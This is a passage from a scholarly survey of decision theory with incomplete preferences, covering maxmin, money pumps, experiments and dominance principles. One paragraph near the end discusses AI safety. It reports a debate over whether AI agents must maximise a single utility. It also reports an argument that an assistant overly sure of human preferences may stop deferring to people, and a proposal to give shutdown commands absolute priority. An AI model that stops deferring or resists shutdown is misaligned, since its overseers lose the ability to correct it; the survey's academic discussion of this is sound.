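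Bewley's theory and the maxmin theory give the same prices for an agent who holds only cash. At a price of 0.5, the worst-case expected gain is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 from buying the rain ticket and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 from selling it, so the maxmin agent, like Bewley's, does not trade. The theories differ if the agent already owns a ticket. The maxmin agent values it at 0.3 and sells at 0.5 to avoid the uncertainty, whereas Bewley's agent prefers not to change its position and keeps the ticket unless the price is above 0.6.

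The maxmin model keeps completeness by giving up full independence. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the chance of rain and, by symmetry, is indifferent between a ticket that pays if it rains and one that pays if it stays dry. Tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket to hold gives an even chance of winning whatever the weather. The maxmin agent prefers this to either ticket, but independence requires indifference because the coin toss only mixes two equally good tickets. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with constant acts, which provide no hedge.

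### Cautious completion

Gilboa and colleagues combine the two rules in one theory, in which a policymaker has two rankings. A preference is "objectively" rational if the policymaker can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively" rational if nobody can convince the policymaker that it is wrong. The objective ranking follows the weak version of Bewley's rule and may be incomplete, but the subjective ranking must be complete because the policymaker eventually has to decide.

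Two axioms link the rankings. Consistency requires that if one act is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good. Caution requires that if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a constant act, the constant act is subjectively at least as good as the uncertain one. Given the other axioms, these two hold exactly when the objective ranking follows Bewley's rule and the subjective ranking follows the maxmin rule, both with the same set of probabilities.

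The rain ticket shows why. For any sure sum up to 0.3, the ticket is at least as good as the sum under every probability, so Consistency makes it subjectively at least as good. For any sure sum above 0.3, the ticket is worse than the sum under at least one probability, so Caution makes the sum subjectively at least as good. The ticket must therefore be worth exactly 0.3, its worst-case value.

Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental but call Caution "rather extreme". If an act brings a large gain in every state except one, where it brings a tiny loss, and the agent cannot exclude any probabilities, Caution favours doing nothing. Without Caution, the agent could apply maxmin to a smaller set of probabilities, or pick one probability from the set and maximise expected utility, much as an agent with rough tastes could adopt a single Aumann utility.

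Inertia is another way to choose between options that the objective ranking does not compare, and it suits situations with a natural default. Gilboa and colleagues compare it to criminal law, where a court that cannot establish guilt must acquit. In a civil case neither party's claim is the default, so the court needs something closer to a complete ranking. Similarly, in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* (1988), Bewley interprets the standard test of a null hypothesis as a way to determine whether it is rational to act as if the hypothesis were true.

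Cautious expected utility, a theory by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, applies maxmin's worst-case rule to tastes instead of beliefs. Each utility function in the agent's set implies a sure sum that is as good as a given lottery, and the agent values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. For example, an even chance of €0 or €100 is worth €50 if utility is proportional to money and €25 if it is proportional to the square root of money. An agent whose set contains only these two functions values the gamble at €25.

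### Incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, separate "indecisiveness in beliefs", which Bewley's theory describes, from "indecisiveness in tastes", which they model with one probability distribution and many utility functions. They show that, given independence and continuity, an axiom of partial completeness jointly characterises the two models. For example, someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies may not know how likely they are to fall ill or how much risk they are willing to bear. Better medical statistics would help only with the first problem.

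If both beliefs and tastes are incomplete, the natural representation is a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane axiomatised such preferences in 1995. Nau explains that the set is typically not convex and may even fall into separate pieces, which makes the usual separation argument hard to apply. Seidenfeld and colleagues had to use transfinite induction instead.

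One of their examples shows what goes wrong when two pairs are averaged. There are two states and three prizes, the worst with utility 0, the best with utility 1, and a third in between. One pair gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the third prize a utility of 0.1. The other pair gives them 0.3 and 0.4. In each state, the third prize contributes the state's probability times the prize's utility. For state 1 this is 0.01 in one pair and 0.12 in the other, which average 0.065. For state 2 it is 0.09 and 0.28, which average 0.185. Dividing by the average probabilities of the states, 0.2 and 0.8, gives the third prize a utility of 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.231 in state 2. The averaged function preserves every preference on which the two pairs agree, but it is not itself a pair, because the prize's utility now depends on the state.

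With complete preferences, a standard axiom prevents this by requiring the same ranking of prizes in every state. Nau shows that without completeness, this axiom guarantees only that the representing set contains at least one genuine pair. In his example with three states, the usual axioms imply only that a certain act has an expected utility of at least 0.5, although every pair that fits the agent's preferences gives it at least 0.564. He eliminates this difference with a stronger axiom of state-independence.

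Karni and Vierø show that incompleteness in beliefs and incompleteness in attitudes to risk interact, so we can't measure them separately and add the results. The agent's doubts about risk depend on how risky a bet seems, which depends on the probabilities. This interaction disappears as the stakes shrink, and for very small bets only beliefs matter, so the model reduces to Bewley's.

### Evidence from choices between portfolios

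*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness and transitivity with data from an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, 154 subjects divided a budget among three securities, each paying out in a different state. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. Prices changed from round to round.

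Suppose a subject chooses portfolio x when y is affordable, and in another round chooses y when x is affordable, and in at least one of these rounds the rejected portfolio would have left money over. Dembo and colleagues count such a reversal as a failure of completeness. They count a longer cycle of choices that contains no reversal as a failure of transitivity. Only 20 of the 154 subjects were fully consistent. The other 134 had reversals, and 25 of them also had longer cycles without a reversal. The median number of reversals across the whole sample was four. Most of the inconsistencies were small. For the median subject, shrinking each budget by 3.6 percent would remove them all.

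These reversals are weak evidence of incomplete preferences. Someone who cannot rank x and y may well pick x once and y later, but so may someone with complete preferences who makes a mistake or changes their mind. Subjects could not report indifference or decline to choose. In a matching experiment, 168 subjects knew all three probabilities, and their median number of reversals was also four. If incomplete beliefs caused the reversals, unknown probabilities should have produced more of them.

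The data do suggest that many people are sensitive to unknown probabilities. Dembo and colleagues fitted a variant of maxmin that gives separate weights to the worst and best cases. This model explained the choices of 43 percent of subjects better than any ranking based on equal probabilities for the three states, while such a ranking did better for 45 percent. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was typically just above one half, which indicates only mild caution.

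### Evidence from urns and from "I don't know"

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) reports a more direct test. Subjects chose between two urns, each holding 100 balls, red and black, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. The mixture in one urn was unknown. The other urn went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, in steps of five balls. In each decision, subjects could also say they were indifferent and let a random device choose.

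This design applies the small-improvement test. Anyone who wants to win prefers an urn with 45 winning balls to one with 40, so nobody can be indifferent between the unknown urn and each of these. A subject with complete preferences should therefore choose the indifference option at most once. Cettolin and Riedl excluded subjects who made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win, which left 35 of 55. Of these, 48 percent chose the indifference option at least twice, mostly in consecutive decisions.

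To check for mistakes, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50 for a new group. Only 10 percent of the 40 subjects in the analysis chose the option more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a third group, the unknown urn paid €20. Subjects now tended to choose the option when the known urn had more winning balls, as Bewley's rule predicts. None of the three groups had a status quo, so the experiments test Bewley's ranking but not inertia.

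Some subjects may have liked the random device because tossing a coin can reduce exposure to unknown probabilities. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a task to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Karni and Vierø describe the test as an offer to keep the random mixture for a price. Someone who values the mixture for its own sake should pay a little for it, but someone who is only avoiding a choice need not. About half of all participants had made earlier choices that conflicted with the complete-preference models under test. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both accounts. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

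*Difficult Decisions* describes another experiment on this problem, which sets limits on the choices that very general models of complete preferences can explain. Choices that violated expected utility usually fell outside these limits too. Such choices also tended to accompany deliberate randomisation, so the two motives may be hard to separate.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online subjects to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used their rankings to predict which of two new gambles they would want, and their payment depended on its prediction. It ignored the "I don't know" answers, so subjects had a reason to give that answer only when they were unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that the scheme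 does not guarantee honesty for every possible belief and preference. But almost all subjects reported indifference when they compared a gamble with itself, which suggests that they understood the difference between being indifferent and not knowing.

Thirty-nine percent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but they gave that answer in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. When the same people had to choose, they violated transitivity far more often, and incompleteness and indifference accounted for about a third of these violations. Ninety-five percent reversed at least one strict preference between the two parts of the experiment. Nielsen and Rigotti treat this as a sign of hidden incompleteness. Mistakes could produce the same reversals, although the reversals were most common in the questions that other subjects had most often answered with "I don't know".

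Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that incomplete tastes, here people's attitudes to risk, are a bigger source of incompleteness than incomplete beliefs. Among subjects who were unsure of the chance of a verb, 43 percent gave at least one "I don't know", compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact probability, the share hardly changed.

Cettolin and Riedl's results point the other way, since repeated indifference almost vanished once they removed the unknown urn. Differences in design may explain part of the conflict. In Cettolin and Riedl's main experiment, both urns paid the same prizes, so attitudes to risk could not make the urns hard to compare. In the version with a sure €7.50, subjects saw the known chances in an ordered list, which makes it easy to settle on one switching point. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles differed in both payoffs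 and came in random order, and a single "I don't know" in 50 comparisons counted as incompleteness.

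## Which norms of rational choice survive without completeness?

### Choosing from a menu

In the standard theory, an agent should choose the best option, meaning one at least as good as every other available option. Without completeness, there may be no such option. On a menu of cocoa and L(0.4), for example, neither is at least as good as the other. The usual replacement is to choose a maximal option, one to which no other available option is strictly preferred. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), find it very plausible that rationality requires this when the agent knows the outcomes. A finite menu always has a maximal option, because strict preference is still transitive and so cannot form a cycle. If the menu is cocoa, L(0.4) and L(0.5), then cocoa and L(0.5) are maximal, but L(0.4) is not because L(0.5) is better.

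A stricter rule permits only options that have the highest expected utility under at least one admissible utility function. The philosopher Caspar Hare proposed a rule of this kind, called prospectism, in 2010. Suppose the menu contains cocoa, L(0.5) and a lottery M that gives cocoa, tea and coffee with chances of 50, 22.5 and 27.5 percent. The expected utility of M is 0.5c + 0.225, which is higher than cocoa's if c is below 0.45 and higher than L(0.5)'s if c is above 0.55. M is therefore maximal, but it does not have the highest expected utility for any value of c. If the agent can also toss a coin between cocoa and L(0.5), the coin toss is better than M for every c, and M is no longer maximal. On any finite menu of drink lotteries, the two rules permit the same options if the agent can randomise in this way.

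Strict preference is transitive, but lack of preference is not. The agent has no preference between L(0.6) and cocoa, or between cocoa and L(0.4), but prefers L(0.6) to L(0.4). Such an agent might pick L(0.4) over cocoa, cocoa over L(0.6), and L(0.6) over L(0.4). Anyone who took each choice to reveal a preference would wrongly infer that the agent's preferences are cyclic. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends such choices as rational. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, showed that a series of trades between incomparable options can leave the agent with something worse than it started with, which cannot happen if the agent is indifferent between the options in each trade.

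### The money pump

Suppose the agent holds L(0.5). A trader offers cocoa for it, and then offers L(0.4) for the cocoa. The options in each trade are incomparable, so the agent may accept both trades and end up with a worse lottery than it started with. Bales and colleagues describe a repeating version, in which the agent would pay a few cents to exchange L(0.4) for L(0.5), and the trader could then start again. Decision theorists call such a scheme a money pump.

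In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational, but concedes that this simple pump is weak. The agent may accept the second trade but doesn't have to, and an agent who keeps the cocoa has lost nothing.

Gustafsson therefore begins by arguing that the agent should refuse the first trade. Accepting both trades is irrational, because the agent could have kept L(0.5). If the agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. By a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, only the options that remain matter to a choice. L(0.5) is no longer available at the second choice, so the fault must lie in the first. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first trade is irrational even if the agent would have kept the cocoa. This leads to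 a rule of precaution, which says that an agent should take an option now if waiting could leave them with something worse and could not leave them with anything they prefer.

Precaution protects the agent from the simple pump but causes a loss in a longer one. The agent again holds L(0.5) and receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. The offers are L(0.45), then L(0.4), then cocoa, and finally a lottery with a 90 percent chance of cocoa and a 10 percent chance of coffee. Gustafsson works backwards from the last offer:

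- The last lottery is incomparable to L(0.5), so the agent might accept it.
- Refusing the cocoa could therefore lead to the last lottery, which is worse than cocoa, or to L(0.5), which the agent doesn't prefer to cocoa. Precaution requires accepting the cocoa.
- The second offer is then a choice between L(0.4) and cocoa, so the agent might take either.
- Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to L(0.4), which is worse than L(0.45), or to cocoa, which the agent doesn't prefer to L(0.45). Precaution requires accepting L(0.45).

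The agent must therefore give up L(0.5) for L(0.45), although refusing every offer would have preserved L(0.5).

One objection is that the agent could resolve never to accept the bad offers. Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain to follow such a tie-breaking rule, and replies that the objection works only if breaking the rule later would be irrational, which would contradict decision-tree separability. The argument therefore depends on whether options the agent has already turned down can affect what it is rational to choose now.

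Another objection to completeness, from Bales and colleagues, is that no finite agent can hold coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson replies that a preference is only a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so an agent need not store every ranking, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This answers the objection about the number of comparisons, but not Aumann's point about rough preferences.

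### Inertia and memory

Bewley's inertia assumption, that an agent gives up the status quo only for something strictly preferred, blocks the simple pump at the first trade. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents can always protect themselves in this way. Agents who do so will show some "anomalies", such as the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Mandler regards these as consequences of rationality rather than violations of it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) gives a similar account of the endowment effect and extends it to the sunk cost effect.

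Inertia also makes the agent miss opportunities. Suppose the trader will offer L(0.6), not L(0.4), for the cocoa. The two trades together would take the agent from L(0.5) to L(0.6), which is strictly better, but an agent who applies inertia to each trade refuses the first one. An agent who knows which offers are coming could apply inertia to whole plans instead, and so accept both trades. But this requires the agent to make the second trade without preferring L(0.6) to the cocoa, and it doesn't help when offers come as a surprise.

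A less restrictive policy is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) argues that agents could follow such a policy, and *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a formal account of how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. After swapping L(0.5) for cocoa, the agent refuses L(0.4) but may accept L(0.6). The policy also works against Gustafsson's longer pump, because an agent who has turned down L(0.45) will not take L(0.4), and an agent who has turned down cocoa will not take the 90 percent chance of it. Refusing the first offer is therefore safe, so the agent no longer needs to accept it as a precaution.

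This policy requires the agent to remember past options, and it violates decision-tree separability because the choice between cocoa and L(0.4) depends on whether the agent once had L(0.5). Gustafsson's charge of honouring sunk costs seems too harsh. People who honour sunk costs usually act against their present preferences, for example by sitting through a film they dislike because they paid for the ticket. The policy never makes the agent choose a less preferred option over a more preferred one. It uses the past only to decide between options that the agent's preferences leave open.

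But such an agent might in effect complete its preferences over time. After giving up L(0.5) for cocoa, it will not swap the cocoa for any lottery with less than a 50 percent chance of tea, as if c were at least 0.5. If it later turns down L(0.6) to keep the cocoa, this bound rises to 0.6. An agent that remembers all its choices therefore acts more and more like someone with a single value for cocoa. A shorter memory leaves the agent more freedom, but a patient trader can exploit it by waiting until it forgets. Participants in the debate call this narrowing "trammelling", and one commenter objected that Petersen's proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that it happens at the start instead of gradually.

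The resemblance to complete preferences has limits. An agent who has turned down both cocoa and L(0.5) may still end with the lottery M, which isn't ranked first under any single value of c. Allowing the agent to toss coins rules M out, but the preferences still don't determine which value of c the agent ends up acting on. Two agents with the same preferences may settle on different values because they received offers in a different order. So the policy may make a series of choices fit one utility function, but that function results from the agent's history and doesn't describe what the agent wanted at the start.

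The same arguments appear in a dispute about whether advanced AI agents must maximise a single utility function to avoid exploitation. Thornley replies that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions, one of which is probably false. Others on this side cite Aumann's doubts about completeness, while their opponents answer that any agent who avoids exploitation will act as if guided by one of Aumann's utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) concerns human preferences instead. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people usually have to pick one even if they find the two incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such people can look irrational to an AI assistant, because they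 may choose differently when they see the same pair again. An assistant that is too sure of what people want, and thinks them irrational, has less reason to defer to them. They conclude that the assistant must allow for incomplete preferences, and their argument does not depend on whether money pumps would threaten the AI's own preferences. They also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks, which violates the Archimedean axiom.

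### Opaque sweetening

Independence raises difficulties even for a single choice. In an example from Hare's 2010 paper, an agent finds items A and B incomparable, and they remain incomparable if a dollar is added to either one. A fair coin decides which of two opaque boxes holds A and which holds B. The agent then learns that the right-hand box also contains a dollar.

A+ and B+ denote the items with the dollar. The right box gives an even chance of A+ or B+, and the left box gives an even chance of A or B. Since A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, independence implies that the agent prefers the right box. But if the agent could look inside, the choice would be between A+ and B or between B+ and A, and the agent would have no preference in either case.

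Hare found good arguments on both sides but leaned towards the view that the agent must take the right box. The dollar is a reason to take it, and the agent knows of no reason to take the left one. Hare also compared the case with one in which a coin flip decides whether A or B goes in a single box, and the agent can take the box with or without an extra dollar. The agent should clearly take the dollar, and the chances of each outcome are the same as in the first case.

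Bales and colleagues disagree. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, in every possible state, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. Taking either box in Hare's first case passes this test. In the single-box case, leaving the dollar fails it, because the agent does worse however the coin landed. So they deny that the chances of the outcomes alone determine what an agent may do.

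Against the argument that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, they describe a charity that offers someone a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin decides which voucher goes in which box. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. The person would much rather have a suit and a casual voucher than any outcome with a suit-shop voucher, and only the left box can give this combination. But both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box has the dollar, so counting each item as a separate reason wrongly favours the right box. This is a good objection to Hare's argument but not to independence, which compares whole outcomes and does not favour the right box here.

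Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism requires taking the right box only if the odds are perfectly balanced. If the roll of a die gives the right box a 1/6 chance of holding A and a 5/6 chance of holding B, prospectism permits either box. But the boxes now offer different chances of A, and the agent cannot say how much that difference matters. The odds also do not have to be perfectly balanced if the agent's preferences limit how far apart A and B can be in value. In the drinks example, let A be L(0.5) and B be cocoa, and suppose the dollar adds 0.05 to the utility of either. If the right box holds cocoa with probability p, its advantage in expected utility is

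0.05 + (2p − 1)(c − 0.5).

This is positive whenever c is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 and p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent prefers the right box for all such values.

Anyone who denies that the agent should prefer the right box must reject stochastic dominance as well as independence. The right box stochastically dominates the left one because we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B, at equal probabilities, and the right box has the better outcome in each pair. Stochastic dominance is a weaker principle than independence and much harder to give up. It seems more plausible to reject Competitiveness and accept that an agent can prefer one box while knowing that this preference would disappear once both were open.

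### Negative Dominance

A second problem for independence is that an agent can prefer a gamble to a sure thing without preferring any of the gamble's outcomes to it. This problem does not involve matching outcomes to states. Suppose two utility functions represent an agent's preferences, and they score the two outcomes of a fair gamble (4, 0) and (0, 4) and a sure thing (1, 1). Both functions give the gamble an expected utility of 2, so the agent prefers it to the sure thing. But the agent prefers neither outcome to the sure thing, because each is worse according to one of the functions.

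This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is preferred to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferred to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle. It permits preferring the right box in Hare's case, since A+ is better than A, so accepting stochastic dominance does not settle whether to accept Negative Dominance.

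Lederman describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. A gamble offers equal chances of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average, the gamble adds one apple and one orange. But the consumer "will only take home whichever of its outcomes arises", and prefers neither outcome to what they already have.

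Lederman shows that independence leads to the same result even if we take averages only when a single good varies, so the result does not depend on averaging across different goods. We write (x, y) for a gain of x apples and y oranges.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, a lottery with equal chances of all four outcomes is also as good as (0, 0).
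3. Changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4) adds four oranges to one outcome and four apples to another. The lottery is now better than (0, 0).
4. Two of its outcomes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges and average (4, −2).
5. By independence, a fair gamble between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is therefore better than (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

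The argument still works if a large enough gain in one good makes up for a loss in the other, as long as some exchanges in each direction remain incomparable to the consumer's present holdings. A defender of both principles could respond by insisting that any average of two incomparable exchanges is also incomparable. The consumer could then be undecided about giving up apples for oranges or about giving up oranges for apples, but not both, and Lederman finds this asymmetry implausible.

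Another reply is to reject the averages in the first and fourth steps. Lederman shows that a conflict remains even if the consumer is averse to risk or values each extra apple less than the last. One can avoid the conflict by representing the consumer with every utility function that never decreases as apples or oranges increase, since independence and Negative Dominance then both hold. But such a consumer has very few preferences. The consumer would not prefer an even chance of a hundred apples or nothing to one sure apple, because some of these functions give a hundred apples no more utility than one.

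Lederman considers giving up independence in response to the conflict, though some readers may take the conflict as another argument for completeness. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with averaging whenever all the outcomes of a lottery are comparable. In the theory used for the proof, each half of the lottery in the second step is as good as nothing, but the whole lottery is not. Lederman acknowledges that the usual explanation for violations of independence, that people value security, does not seem to apply here, so the theory needs a new justification.

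One can keep the whole multi-utility theory by giving up Negative Dominance, and repeated gambles give a reason to give it up. If the consumer accepts the fruit gamble a hundred times, the chance of ending with more apples and more oranges is about 99.9 percent. Under Negative Dominance, the consumer can prefer the whole series to nothing, because many of its outcomes are better than nothing, but cannot prefer any single gamble in it. A defender of Negative Dominance can reply that the consumer may still accept every gamble without preferring it, and that a near-certain gain over a hundred gambles does not help someone who will face only one.
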